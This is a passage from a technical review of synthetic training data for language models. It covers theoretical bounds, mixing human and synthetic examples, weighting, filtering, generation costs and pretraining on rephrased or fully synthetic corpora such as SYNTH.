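These bounds include the source model only as a cause of mismatch, although it also contributes knowledge from its own training. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, Gan and Liu (2025) try to account for that contribution in few-shot generation for a student that is itself a pretrained language model.

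Their bound limits the difference between the student's error on the real task and its error on the synthetic training examples. The first part of the bound is proportional to

$$D_{TV}(P, M) + D_{TV}(M, Q),$$

where $M$ is the distribution of the source model's output and $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is half of $d_1$. The first distance depends on how well the source model suits the task, and the second on the prompt and any later filtering. But going from $P$ to $Q$ by way of $M$ can make the mismatch look worse than it is. A general chatbot writes about everything, so its output as a whole is far from film reviews, even if a good prompt makes it write very realistic ones.

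The second part shrinks as the number of synthetic examples grows, and as the "information gain" grows. Information gain is the total information in the source model's output minus the part it shares with the prompt. A source model adds little information if it only rewords the examples in its prompt, and more if it writes about cases they don't cover. This could explain how a large synthetic dataset trains a better student than the few real examples behind it. However, information gain counts noise as well as useful information. Raising the temperature until the model writes random words would also increase it, and only the other terms in the bound could penalise that.

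Gan and Liu also define a measure of how much better a student generalises from synthetic data than from the original examples. They prove only an upper limit on this benefit. A larger information gain raises the limit but does not guarantee a larger benefit.

An illustration of the theory uses clusters of points instead of text. Some clusters appeared in the real examples, some belonged to the task but were missing from the examples, and others were irrelevant. The source model could produce all of them. Synthetic data helped more when the real examples missed more of the relevant clusters, and less when the source model produced more irrelevant ones. The benefit therefore depends on the source model already covering the missing cases, and narrow synthetic text may not meet this condition.

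In a small text trial, Gan and Liu had GPT-4o write instructions and answers after seeing 3, 10 or 20 human-written examples, then trained GPT-2 students on each set. Another model rated the students' answers from 1 to 10. The published scores are these ratings converted into shares that add up to 1. The untrained model scored 0.141, the students trained on the three synthetic sets scored 0.186, 0.197 and 0.202, and the one trained on human data scored 0.275. If the conversion used the average ratings directly, human data raised the rating by about 0.67 points and the best synthetic set raised it by about 0.36.

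The evidence that information gain caused the improvement is weak. Gan and Liu could not measure this gain directly, so they measured how strongly the synthetic data depended on the human training set, taking lower dependence as a sign of higher gain. Going from 3 to 20 examples reduced this dependence by only about 0.3%. They say they lacked the computing resources to validate the theory in realistic language-model training.

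## Real examples, weighting and selection as remedies

Most remedies use some real data, because the real cases missing from synthetic text and the errors in its labels cannot be identified from that text alone. The simplest remedy is to add human examples to the training set, and a small number can make a large difference.

### Replacing human examples with synthetic ones

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, replaced human training examples with synthetic ones step by step while keeping the training set the same size. Of their eight datasets, four (FEVER, SciFact, WANLI and Factify) require the student to decide whether a passage supports a claim, and the rest require it to answer a question about a passage.

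For every human example, GPT-3.5-Turbo received that example's passage and wrote a new claim, or a new question with its answer. Each prompt also contained three human examples. The prompts for claims specified the label, because otherwise about 90% of the claims were true. The student model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

On almost every dataset, the student's performance fell little until 90% of its training examples were synthetic, then fell far more as the last 10% became synthetic too. The table shows the question-answering results as BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences an answer shares with the human answer.

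| Dataset | No synthetic data | 50% synthetic | 90% synthetic | 100% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (passages of many kinds) | 47.9 | 38.7 | 44.5 | 18.2 |
| FairytaleQA (children's stories) | 39.3 | 39.2 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| QAConv (emails and discussions) | 35.1 | 33.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| ROPES (applying a principle to a new case) | 67.0 | 63.1 | 71.0 | 62.1 |

Ashok and May then looked more closely at the last step, using training sets of 5,000 examples. Replacing 125 synthetic examples with human ones raised the BLEU score, averaged over three runs, by 2 points on QAConv, 9 on FairytaleQA, 10 on ROPES and 19 on CoQA. The pattern also appeared with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as source models, and with student models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It was less reliable when the training set had only 1,000 examples.

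So few examples can hardly cover every case that the other 4,875 miss. They may help mainly by showing the student the conventions of a particular dataset. On CoQA, the share of answers that exactly matched the human one fell from 36.2% to 13.6% over the last step. Two looser measures check whether one answer contains the other. One of them roughly halved, and the other stayed at 58.2%. This would happen if the student often gave correct but longer answers, and GPT-3.5's answers did tend to be longer than people's. On ROPES and QAConv both looser measures fell, so length does not explain the whole loss.

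Another experiment supports this. When Ashok and May trained student models on two fact-verification datasets and tested them on a third, accuracy fell steadily as the synthetic share of the training data rose, by 5.6 to 7.4 points in total, with no sharp drop when the last human data was replaced. Human data was still better, but a small amount of it no longer had an outsized effect.

The synthetic FEVER claims made worse training data than the human ones even though fewer of them were duplicates (5.5% versus 20.3%), so repetition does not explain the losses on fact verification. GPT-3.5 also took more of its wording from the passage than people did, so a model trained on its text may get fewer examples of facts stated in different words.

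Human examples can also correct a specific fault in synthetic data. Using prompts that named a topic, Li, Bonatti and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write 1,000 questions for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Of these, 230 contained words such as "only" or "significant", which often indicated that the answer was no. A student trained on the 1,000 questions reached a macro-F1 of 0.19. Adding 100 human examples raised it to 0.75, close to the 0.77 of a student trained on 1,000 human examples.

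Having the source model reword the questions worked equally well, scoring 0.77. But 208 of the reworded questions still contained the suspicious words, so something else in the original phrasing must also have misled the student. The human examples helped even though nobody knew exactly what was wrong.

Across six tasks, adding 100 human examples to 1,000 synthetic ones raised the average score by between 3 points (film reviews) and 16 points (emotions in tweets). These are averages over five kinds of prompt, three of which already contained examples drawn from the same 100. Synthetic examples were much less useful when human data was plentiful. Adding them to 1,000 human examples improved scores on only four of the six tasks, each by less than 5%.

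### What a human example is worth

Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples it takes to match 200 additional human ones. They trained students on synthetic sets of different sizes and fitted the curve

$$y = a_0 + a_1 \ln x,$$

where $x$ is the number of synthetic examples and $y$ the score. They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set and read off the curve how large a purely synthetic set would have to be for the same score. If the 200 human examples are worth $m$ additional synthetic ones, human annotation is cheaper when

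$$200\,c_{\text{human}} < m\,c_{\text{synthetic}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{c_{\text{human}}}{c_{\text{synthetic}}} < \frac{m}{200}.$$

Ashok and May report that $m$ is usually at least ten times the number of human examples. If $m$ is exactly ten times that number, or 2,000 synthetic examples for 200 human ones, human annotation is cheaper when a human example costs less than ten times as much as a synthetic one. The break-even ratio varies greatly between datasets, as the table shows.

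| Dataset | Synthetic examples equal to 200 human ones (median) | Break-even price ratio |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 237 | 1.2 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI | 16,905 | 85 |
| FairytaleQA | 36,901 | 185 |

(The paper gives a ratio of 73 for WANLI, but the sentence has the two prices the wrong way round.)

The large numbers, such as the mean of about 282,000 examples for FairytaleQA, are very uncertain because once the curve is almost flat, a small difference in score corresponds to a huge difference in the number of examples. Ashok and May treat the FairytaleQA figure as a sign that human data may allow scores that no amount of synthetic data would reach, not as a literal count. On FEVER the ratio is low because the student soon stops improving with either kind of data.

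At actual prices, synthetic text is often the cheaper option. In the film-review experiment by Ding and colleagues, a human-labelled sentence cost roughly 240 to 330 times as much as one that GPT-3 wrote. At that ratio, generating more text would be cheaper on all four datasets, provided that more text can reach the target.

### How much synthetic text to add

A developer with a fixed set of human examples has to decide how much synthetic text to add to it. Shidani and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, error first falls and then rises as the synthetic share grows. A little synthetic data steadies a student that has few real examples, while too much pulls it towards the source model's mistakes. For one kind of regression, the best number of synthetic examples is

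$$M^* \propto \left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{D}\right)^{a} N^{\,b},$$

where $N$ is the number of real examples, $\sigma^2$ the noise in their labels, and $D$ the mismatch between the synthetic and the true relationship. The exponent $a$ lies between 0.22 and 0.25, and $b$ between 0.75 and 0.78. Someone with sixteen times as many real examples should therefore use only eight or nine times as many synthetic ones. Shidani and colleagues confirmed the U-shaped curve on images but did not test it on text.

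*Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a student model that finds names, places and dates in animals' medical records. With the number of training steps held fixed, the model's F1 was 0.886 on real data alone, 0.895 with half synthetic data, and below the real-data score with 90% synthetic data. The gain with half synthetic data is smaller than the usual variation between runs, so the synthetic data did no harm at that level but may not have helped. In pretraining, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found the best results when about 30% of the data was one kind of rephrased text.

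Mixing human and synthetic data can also be worse than using either alone. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained student models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as better. A human-judged pair cost about $1.30. A synthetic pair, for which one model wrote both responses and another chose between them, cost 1 to 2 cents. They scored each student by the share of test prompts on which a third model preferred the student's response to a reference response.

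The students made most of their improvement with the first few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic pairs. Human pairs became competitive in helpfulness only at $13,000, and never caught up in summarization. Banerjee and colleagues then spent 95 to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human pairs and the rest on synthetic ones. At the 99% split, the remaining 1% bought roughly as many synthetic pairs as there were human ones. On average, almost none of these mixtures beat the better of the two pure datasets. In summarization, Llama 3.1 won 52 to 56% of comparisons after training on a mixture, 59% after training on human data alone and 72% after training on synthetic data alone.

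This conflicts with Ashok and May's result, but the two studies scored students differently. Ashok and May compared students' answers with human ones, so learning a dataset's conventions raised their scores. In the later study, a language model judged the responses and may have scored the synthetic ones higher for their style. The quality of the human data mattered too. The preferences in one human dataset came from Reddit votes, and training on it made all three students less helpful.

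### Weighting the examples

In an ordinary mixture, every example has the same influence on the student. Training normally minimises the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \hat{P}(y_i \mid x_i;\theta),$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the probability that a student with parameters $\theta$ gives to the intended label $y_i$ of text $x_i$. A weighted loss multiplies each term by a weight:

$$L_w(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log \hat{P}(y_i \mid x_i;\theta).$$

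*Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) points out that selecting data is an extreme form of weighting. An example with weight 2 counts twice, and one with weight 0 is left out.

Kuo, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal*, start from the weight

$$w_i = \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i)}{Q(y_i \mid x_i)},$$

which compares how likely the label is for this text in real data, $P$, and in synthetic data, $Q$. On average, this makes each label count as much as it would if people had labelled the synthetic texts. The density ratio also compares how often the texts themselves occur, but Kuo and colleagues leave that part out, assuming that a good prompt makes the source model write the same mix of texts as people. Their weights can therefore reduce the influence of mislabelled sarcasm, but they cannot make up for sarcasm that the source model never wrote.

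Neither probability is known, so the method estimates both by training one BERT classifier on 200 to 400 human examples and another on the synthetic dataset, then applying both to every synthetic example. Suppose a review is labeled "positive", and the first classifier gives that label a probability of 0.3 while the second gives it 0.9. The weight is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33, so the example has little effect on the student's training. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the weight is 1.5. A second version replaces the classifier trained on synthetic data with the student itself, so the weights change during training. This version needs less computation and gives more weight to examples that the student has not yet learned.

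GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the synthetic texts after seeing eight human examples. The table shows the accuracy of BERT students on human test sets.

| Training data and loss | Sentiment of financial news | Irony in tweets | Recognising paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200–400 human examples | 78.1 | 62.5 | 73.2 |
| Synthetic, ordinary loss | 77.4 | 76.9 | 72.0 |
| Synthetic, fixed weights | 82.1 | 81.9 | 75.8 |
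| Synthetic, changing weights | 82.7 | 78.4 | 75.8 |
| Full human dataset, ordinary loss | 84.7 | 68.8 | 80.9 |

Without weights, training on thousands of synthetic examples worked less well than training on a few hundred human ones on two of the three tasks. Weighting added 1.5 to 5.3 points, but results were still 2 points below those from the full human dataset on financial news and 5 points below on paraphrases. On irony, synthetic data beat human data, as it had in the 2023 study by Li, Zhu and colleagues.

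Weighting does not always help. An older method, which learns a separate weight for every example, did worse than the ordinary loss on all three tasks. The fixed weights also lowered accuracy on irony from 78.8% to 74.2% when the student was a larger BERT and the classifier trained on synthetic data was a small one, whereas the changing weights raised it to 81.3%. The weighted students had higher accuracy than GPT-3.5 itself, but lower macro-F1 on financial news and paraphrases.

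The main comparison also lacks a student trained on both the synthetic data and the few hundred human examples. This is the obvious alternative, since anyone who can estimate the weights already has those examples.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) compares weighted and unweighted mixtures of 45,000 human judgments of which response is better and 110,000 such judgments by Google's Gemini. Adding the Gemini judgments without weights gave no better result than using the human ones alone. Combining the two sets with learned weights gave the best result. Gemini supplied only labels, so the result may not hold for text written by a model.

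In dialogues, a reply that looks fine on its own may belong to a conversation that makes no progress. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore weights each conversation as a whole, using a small added network that calculates the weight from the text. Training has two levels: the student learns from the weighted conversations, and the network adjusts the weights so that the resulting student does well on real conversations set aside for this purpose. The network does not have to grow with the dataset, unlike the older method, which needs a separate weight for each example.

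### Recombining attributes

Weighting can only change how much each existing text counts in training. To get different texts, a developer has to change how the source model writes. In *Attributes as Textual Genes*, Han, Liu and Huang (2025) borrow a procedure from genetic algorithms, which search for good solutions by combining and altering earlier ones.

The researchers first ask a language model which attributes of a text matter for the task, and choose from its suggestions. For sentences about chemicals and proteins, these include length, sentence structure and how close together the chemical and protein names are. They start with a small pool of human-written texts. At each step, a program picks the two unused texts that are furthest apart in meaning and randomly divides the attributes into three groups. The source model then writes a new text that takes the first group of attributes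 from one text and the second group from the other, and changes the third. The new text joins the pool and can be picked in later steps.

The table compares this with a simple prompt and prompts that draw attribute values from a fixed list. GPT-4o generated the data, and every prompt contained two example texts. The first six rows are F1 scores, and the last two measure overlap with human summaries.

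| Task | Simple prompt | Listed attributes | Recombined attributes | Full human dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 81.8 | 81.3 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Forum topics (50 classes) | 52.2 | 49.2 | 49.8 | 77.2 |
| Chemicals and proteins | 72.0 | 73.6 | 81.6 | 82.1 |
| Drug interactions | 60.1 | 61.9 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| Relations in web text | 68.1 | 71.1 | 78.9 | 92.4 |
| Relations in news | 71.2 | 73.3 | 85.3 | 88.0 |
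| Summaries of scientific papers | 26.0 | 26.2 | 27.8 | 29.6 |
| Summaries of health questions | 23.0 | 26.1 | 27.2 | 28.7 |

Listed attributes helped only a little on most tasks. Recombination added 5 to 14 points over the simple prompt on five of the six classification tasks and nearly closed the gap with human data for chemicals and proteins. It failed on forum topics, where human data remained 27 points ahead. Some human datasets are very large (the one for news topics has 120,000 texts), so part of the remaining gap may come from their size.

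The results depend on what the model recombines. When Han and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B recombine words instead of attributes, the score for chemicals and proteins dropped from 77.2 to 52.7.

The recombined texts were still less varied than human ones. On all eight datasets, pairs of recombined texts were closer in meaning on average than pairs of human texts. For news, the average similarity was 0.13 in the recombined data and 0.03 in the human data. This was true even on the three relation tasks where the synthetic vocabulary was larger than the human one.

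Adding as many recombined texts as there were human examples raised F1 by an average of 1.9 points across the classification tasks, compared with 0.9 for texts from the simple prompt. Texts from the simple prompt made both kinds of summary worse, but the recombined texts did not. The benefit was generally larger when class sizes were very unequal, because synthetic data can supply as many examples of a rare class as of a common one.

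### Using several source models

A single model tends to write in its own narrow way, so another approach is to combine text from several models. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated comments on about 7,500 YouTube videos with 35 models from nine providers, using up to about 15 models per video. Some prompts described only the video. Others also named an aspect to comment on, such as a phone's technical features or a joke familiar to the channel's viewers. Tripto and colleagues found these aspects, eight or nine per video, by grouping the real comments.

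A simple calculation shows what combining models can achieve. Suppose two comments by the same model differ by 0.4 on average, and two by different models differ by 0.6. With $K$ models writing equally many comments, two random comments come from the same model with probability $1/K$, so the average difference is

$$\frac{1}{K}\times 0.4 + \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\times 0.6.$$

Variety is 0.50 with two models, 0.56 with five and 0.59 with fifteen, and it cannot exceed 0.6 however many models are used. Tripto and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. Variety rose sharply with the first few models but little with the rest, and models from different providers added more than models from the same one.

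Human comments varied the most in meaning and wording. Next came comments that used aspects, whether written by one model or several, then comments from several models without aspects, and finally those from a single model without aspects. Changing only a single model's sampling settings made no significant difference. For features such as emotion, humour and sarcasm, comments from several models without aspects came closest to human variety, but using aspects gave more realistic proportions.

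Small groups of model comments could be as varied as human ones, but variety fell faster in model comments than in human ones as the number of comments grew. A check on a few dozen samples would therefore miss much of the difference.

The more varied comments were hardly better as training data. BERT classifiers trained on comments by a single model reached a macro-F1 of 0.63 when classifying emotions in human comments. Using several models gave 0.62, and adding aspects gave 0.64 with either one model or several. Training on human comments also gave 0.64. Combining human and synthetic comments gave 0.66, and raised the F1 for fear, one of the weakest categories, from 0.46 to 0.61. Comments by a single model without aspects were already almost as good for training as human comments, so this task is a poor test of whether variety matters.

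### Filtering the texts

Filtering discards the source model's texts that seem least useful and leaves the rest unchanged. Choosing a criterion is difficult because one that favours correct or typical texts may remove the unusual ones that the student model needs. Guha and colleagues got worse students when they selected mathematics solutions for correctness, and Lago and colleagues got worse students when they kept only the easiest synthetic film reviews.

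Real examples are a better reference point. Schindler and Ruz (2026), in *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification*, measure how far each generated text is in meaning from the human examples of its class. They keep the closer texts and also use the distances as weights. Across 13 datasets, classifiers trained on the results scored 2.6 points higher on average than with SMOTE, an older method that creates new points between existing examples. The comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from filtering and how much from using a language model. Such a filter also cannot widen coverage much, because it rejects texts that are far from the few human examples.

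*Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) selects synthetic examples by their effect on the student model. Each training example has a gradient, the direction in which it pushes the student's parameters, and the method uses the gradients of real examples to estimate which synthetic ones are useful. It improved accuracy with fewer synthetic examples, on images and in fine-tuning language models, without a separate model to judge the examples.

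A developer can also select data earlier, by choosing which examples go into the prompt. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) chooses examples by how useful they are to the student model at its current stage of training, then generates new data based on them. This took less data to reach the same improvement than generating everything at once, and simple selection rules worked better than elaborate judgments by a language model.

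### The cost of the remedies

The cost of human data varies greatly and is highest for tasks that need detailed labels. *Investigating Cost-Efficiency of LLM-Generated Training Data for Conversational Semantic Frame Analysis* (Matta, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used Japanese interviews about cooking. The student model had to mark each action, such as frying, and details such as its ingredient, time and temperature. Collecting and labelling one human dialogue cost about $133, while GPT-4 wrote and labelled one for about $3.

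With budgets of $200 to $1,600, the best student models were always trained on a mixture of human dialogues and dialogues written by GPT-4. The smaller the budget, the larger the share that should go to synthetic data. Even at $1,600, spending a tenth of the budget on synthetic dialogues improved the student considerably.

For larger budgets, up to $12,800, Matta and colleagues tested only human dialogues that GPT-4 had labelled. Adding these to fully human data helped with finding actions when the budget was below $6,400, and with finding details when it was below $3,200. Above those amounts, spending everything on fully human data worked best. They expect the same to hold for dialogues written by GPT-4, whose benefit had levelled off by the time they had spent $840 on them.

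These figures leave out the human examples in GPT-4's prompts. The labelling prompts alone used three complete human dialogues, which would cost about $400, or twice the smallest budget. Matta and colleagues also used 269 short human passages to decide when to stop training. At the average price of their human data, those would cost another $2,300.

Nearly all of these remedies require some real examples, but people turn to synthetic data because they lack them. Mixing uses real examples for training, weighting uses them to estimate the weights, and filtering uses them for comparison. Even the aspects for the YouTube comments came from human comments at first. Tripto and colleagues later had a language model propose aspects for newer videos instead, and the gap in variety between generated and human comments stayed about the same. Combining several models without aspects also requires no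 human text, but the resulting emotion classifier was no better than one trained on a single model's output.

The objection is not decisive for many developers, because a few hundred real examples may be enough, and they need some real labelled text anyway to test the student. They must keep the test examples separate from those used for training or weighting, or the score will be too high. Synthetic data can still add a good deal to those real examples. In Kuo and colleagues' experiments, the best weighted students scored 2.7 to 19.4 points higher than students trained on the few hundred real examples alone.

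The objection is stronger when synthetic text is used to protect privacy. A hospital that adds real notes to the training set or to prompts can no longer say that the student model learned only from invented patients. The objection is strongest for rare cases. A hospital with no record of a particular complication has no real examples for weighting or filtering the synthetic descriptions, or for testing whether the student would recognise a real case.

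## Pretraining on synthetic text

Most of the students so far started from a pretrained model, whose earlier training on human text could partly make up for gaps in the synthetic data. A model in pretraining starts from random weights and has to learn grammar, facts and styles of writing from one corpus, often trillions of tokens long. If that corpus has no recipes or no Danish, the gap affects everything people later build on the model. Training a small student on TinyStories to write good stories is therefore a much easier test of synthetic data than pretraining a general-purpose model.

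Developers turn to language models for pretraining text because computing power has grown much faster than the supply of good human text.

### Rephrasing and writing from nothing

Synthetic pretraining text is usually either rephrased web text or "textbooks". A source model produces rephrased text by rewriting a web page, for example as an encyclopedia article. It writes textbooks from at most a topic or an outline, supplying the content from what it learned in training.

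Microsoft's Phi models made the textbook method well known. *It's All Training* (2026) recounts that Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained mostly on synthetic textbooks, matched the scores of much larger models. Later Phi models added selected web pages back to the training data. Phi-4's developers argued that synthetic text particularly helps reasoning when training budgets are large, but acknowledged that it can leave a model with weak factual knowledge.

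Kang, Ardalani and colleagues used both methods in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, and their samples show the difference. One web page advertised a cooling part for Porsches built between 1978 and 1989. The rephrased article kept the years, the performance figures and the two available finishes, and turned the page's fragments into sentences. A question-and-answer version kept the same facts but garbled one of them. Its answer to a question about the standard part's cooling area was "100% more cooling area than the stock unit".

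To write a textbook, the source model first turned a web page into an outline of ten chapters, then wrote each chapter from that outline. One outline, about the Baltimore Orioles' spring training, mistakenly listed the Gulf Coast League as one of the baseball team's fields. The chapter prompts did not include the original page, so the model could not use it to correct the mistake.

Rephrasing keeps more of the variety of human writing because people have already chosen the topics and supplied the facts. A million web pages provide a million starting points, including rare ones that a source model would seldom produce on its own. Datology AI, a company that prepares training data, also says that rephrasing gives better coverage and costs less, since a small source model is enough.

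Rephrasing still loses some detail. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rephrased documents averaged 708 tokens and the originals 1,243, partly because the output was limited to 1,024 tokens. The wording also comes from the source model, so rephrasing preserves variety of content better than variety of style.

### More than a thousand pretraining runs

Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 language models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The human-written text came from unfiltered Common Crawl, a collection of web pages. Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, generated three kinds of synthetic text: articles in the style of Wikipedia, questions and answers, and textbooks for four audiences, from schoolchildren to experts.

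The main experiments compared ten corpora. One was entirely human, and for each kind of synthetic text there were corpora with 33%, 67% and 100% of it. Kang and colleagues scored the students by their loss on human text, including books, court opinions, film subtitles and medical abstracts. For each corpus they then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the student and the amount of data:

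$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The first term shrinks as the student grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. $E$ is the loss that would remain with a student of unlimited size and unlimited data. Simpler versions vary only $N$ or only $D$. The version that varies only $D$, fitted on runs of up to 100 billion tokens, predicted the losses at 200 billion tokens with an average error of 0.41%.

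No purely synthetic corpus clearly beat web text. Rephrased text alone did about as well for a student with 1 billion parameters, but worse for larger students, according to the fitted curves. Textbooks alone did notably worse. Every kind of synthetic text worked better when mixed with human text. With rephrased text, mixtures that were one third and two thirds synthetic gave similar results. The share mattered more for textbooks. A corpus with one third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, while one with two thirds stayed behind it.

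With large amounts of data, students trained on one third rephrased text needed 5 to 10 times fewer tokens to reach the same loss as students trained on web text. This figure leaves out the compute used for rephrasing. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* that training takes 6 arithmetic operations per token for each of the student's parameters. Rephrasing takes about 4 per token for each of the source model's parameters, half for reading the original and half for writing the new version.

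The table applies this estimate to a student with 1 billion parameters, a source model with 7 billion and a fivefold saving in tokens.

| | Web text alone | One third rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 200 billion | 40 billion |
| Of these, rephrased | 0 | 13.3 billion |
| Operations for training | 12 × 10²⁰ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Operations for rephrasing | 0 | 3.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Total operations | 12 × 10²⁰ | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |

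Rephrasing takes more compute here than training, so using a fifth of the tokens only halves the total compute. Using a tenth would cut it to about a quarter. Rephrasing saves more compute when several students share the same rephrased text, or when the student is larger than the source model.

To find the best share of synthetic text, Kang and colleagues trained about 400 more students on corpora with ten different proportions of it. For rephrased articles, they estimated the best share at about 30% at every scale they tested. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in the smallest runs towards 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. The exact figure of 30% is uncertain and presumably an interpolation, because they tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between.

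The scaling laws also project a lower $E$ for nearly every corpus containing synthetic text, even pure textbooks, than for web text alone. This projection deserves little weight because textbooks did notably worse than web text in the actual runs. Using unfiltered web pages as the human text may also have favoured rephrasing, which cleans up messy pages.

Larger source models did not reliably write better training text. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rephrase the same pages, then trained 1-billion-parameter student models on 5 billion tokens, up to 20% of them from the rephrased text. The 8-billion model's text was consistently better than the 3-billion model's. The 70-billion model's articles were consistently worse than the 8-billion model's, and its questions and answers were about as good. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*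 (2026), which tested prompts, source models and source texts separately, found no benefit from source models above 1 billion parameters. The studies differ on the minimum size, but both suggest that a model needs only modest ability to rephrase text that already contains the facts.

It is less clear why mixtures work so well. Common Crawl had the widest vocabulary of the training corpora and the word frequencies closest to those of the test texts, yet models trained on the mixtures performed better. Single-word similarity is a crude measure, but vocabulary coverage evidently cannot explain the result by itself. Kang and colleagues suspect a trade-off between the breadth of web text and the cleaner writing in rephrased text.

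### Larger students and limited human text

Roberts and colleagues added the share of rephrased text to the scaling law and included the compute used for rephrasing. Their human text was FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web collection, and they used SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to rephrase pages as tables, tutorials, mathematical explanations or lists of common questions. The estimated best share of rephrased text rose with the compute budget, from under 10% at $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations to 32% at $10^{22}$.

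They then trained students with 22 billion parameters at the larger budget. Of the four shares they tried (0, 32, 50 and 100%), 32% gave the best average on 16 kinds of human text. The table shows some of these results in bits per byte (lower is better), a form of the loss that does not depend on the tokenizer.

| Test text | Student, human text only | Student, 32% rephrased | Source model |
|---|---|---|---|
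| Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103) | 0.682 | 0.673 | 0.711 |
| Web pages (C4) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Posts from 4chan | 1.162 | 1.023 | 0.952 |
| Program code | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of all 16 | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

The student reached a lower loss than its source model on 10 of the 16 kinds of text, so the source model's loss does not limit the student's. But a third of the average improvement over training on human text came from code, while results on ordinary web pages improved only slightly or not at all. SmolLM2 had trained on much more code than FineWeb-Edu contains, so its rewrites probably passed on some of what it had learned from that code. In separate tests of mathematics and code, training only on rephrased text worked far better than training only on human text.

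Another experiment largely removed this advantage. Roberts and colleagues limited the human text to 5 billion tokens and pretrained a source model of the same size as the student on that text alone, then trained it to rephrase using 1,000 examples from a stronger model. Repeating the human text made students worse after about three passes. For students of 550 million to 3 billion parameters, adding rephrased text gave a lower loss than any amount of repetition. Rephrasing therefore helps even when the source model has learned almost nothing beyond what is in the human text, perhaps because a student learns more from a reworded fact than from a repeated sentence.

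The best share of synthetic text depends on how much human text is available. In this experiment, it rose from 13% to 71% for the largest student as the training budget grew from 3 passes' worth of computing to 24. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which also repeated its human text, found the best results with about 12.5% synthetic text for a 3-billion-parameter student and 25% for a 6-billion-parameter one. Since 25% was the highest share tested at the larger size, the best share there may be higher. Kang and colleagues, who did not have to repeat human text, found instead that larger students tolerated a high synthetic share slightly less well.

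The quality of the human text also matters. When Roberts and colleagues repeated their study with DCLM, another filtered web corpus, rephrasing still helped, but less.

### A fully synthetic recipe

In September 2026, researchers at the company Pleias and several universities published *It's All Training*, which describes a training recipe that uses no web text. A single synthetic dataset called SYNTH, with almost 80 billion tokens, replaces both the web corpus and the later stages in which a model usually learns to follow instructions and reason.

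The human text behind SYNTH is about 80 million tokens long, a thousandth of the dataset's size. It comes mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, most of them on a list of articles that Wikipedia's editors consider vital. A model based on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 writes questions about each passage. A program varies the type of question, its difficulty, the imagined user and the language. Another model receives the question, the passage and a related passage, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious reply, so that models trained on the data do not learn to answer everything confidently.

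"Fully synthetic" applies only to the student model's training data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the examples used to train the helper models, and both Gemini and Gemma were trained on vast amounts of human-written text.

To separate the effect of the data from that of the student's design, the researchers trained three students with about 600 million parameters in the same way, one on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia, and one on educational PDF documents. The two trained on human text could not produce valid multiple-choice answers, so the researchers trained them further on about 100 million tokens of conversations and test questions. The table shows each student's accuracy and total computing time, which for the SYNTH student includes a share of the computing time used to generate the data.

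| Pretraining data | 22 multiple-choice tests (%) | 8 open-ended tests (%) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 26.1 | 10.2 | 945 |
| Educational PDFs | 25.1 | 13.5 | 1,019 |
| SYNTH | 42.2 | 24.3 | 2,379 |

The SYNTH student did much better, but guessing gives about 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions. The students trained on human text showed almost no learning on those tests, so they are a weak baseline. The open-ended tests are more informative. The reasoning in SYNTH explains little of the advantage on those tests, since a student trained without the reasoning still scored 22.0%.

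The SYNTH student scored 4.7 points below Qwen3-0.6B, another developer's model, on the multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points below it on the open-ended ones. It was trained on 158 billion tokens, compared with about 36 trillion for Qwen3. The models differ in much more than their data, so the comparison mainly shows that a small student can score this close to Qwen3-0.6B after training on far less text.

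The drawback is narrow coverage. The researchers asked a larger SYNTH model about people and things from the articles used to build the dataset, and about others whose Wikipedia articles were not used. They compared it with OLMoE, a model trained on web text that uses the same number of parameters for each token. Another model checked the claims in each answer against Wikipedia.

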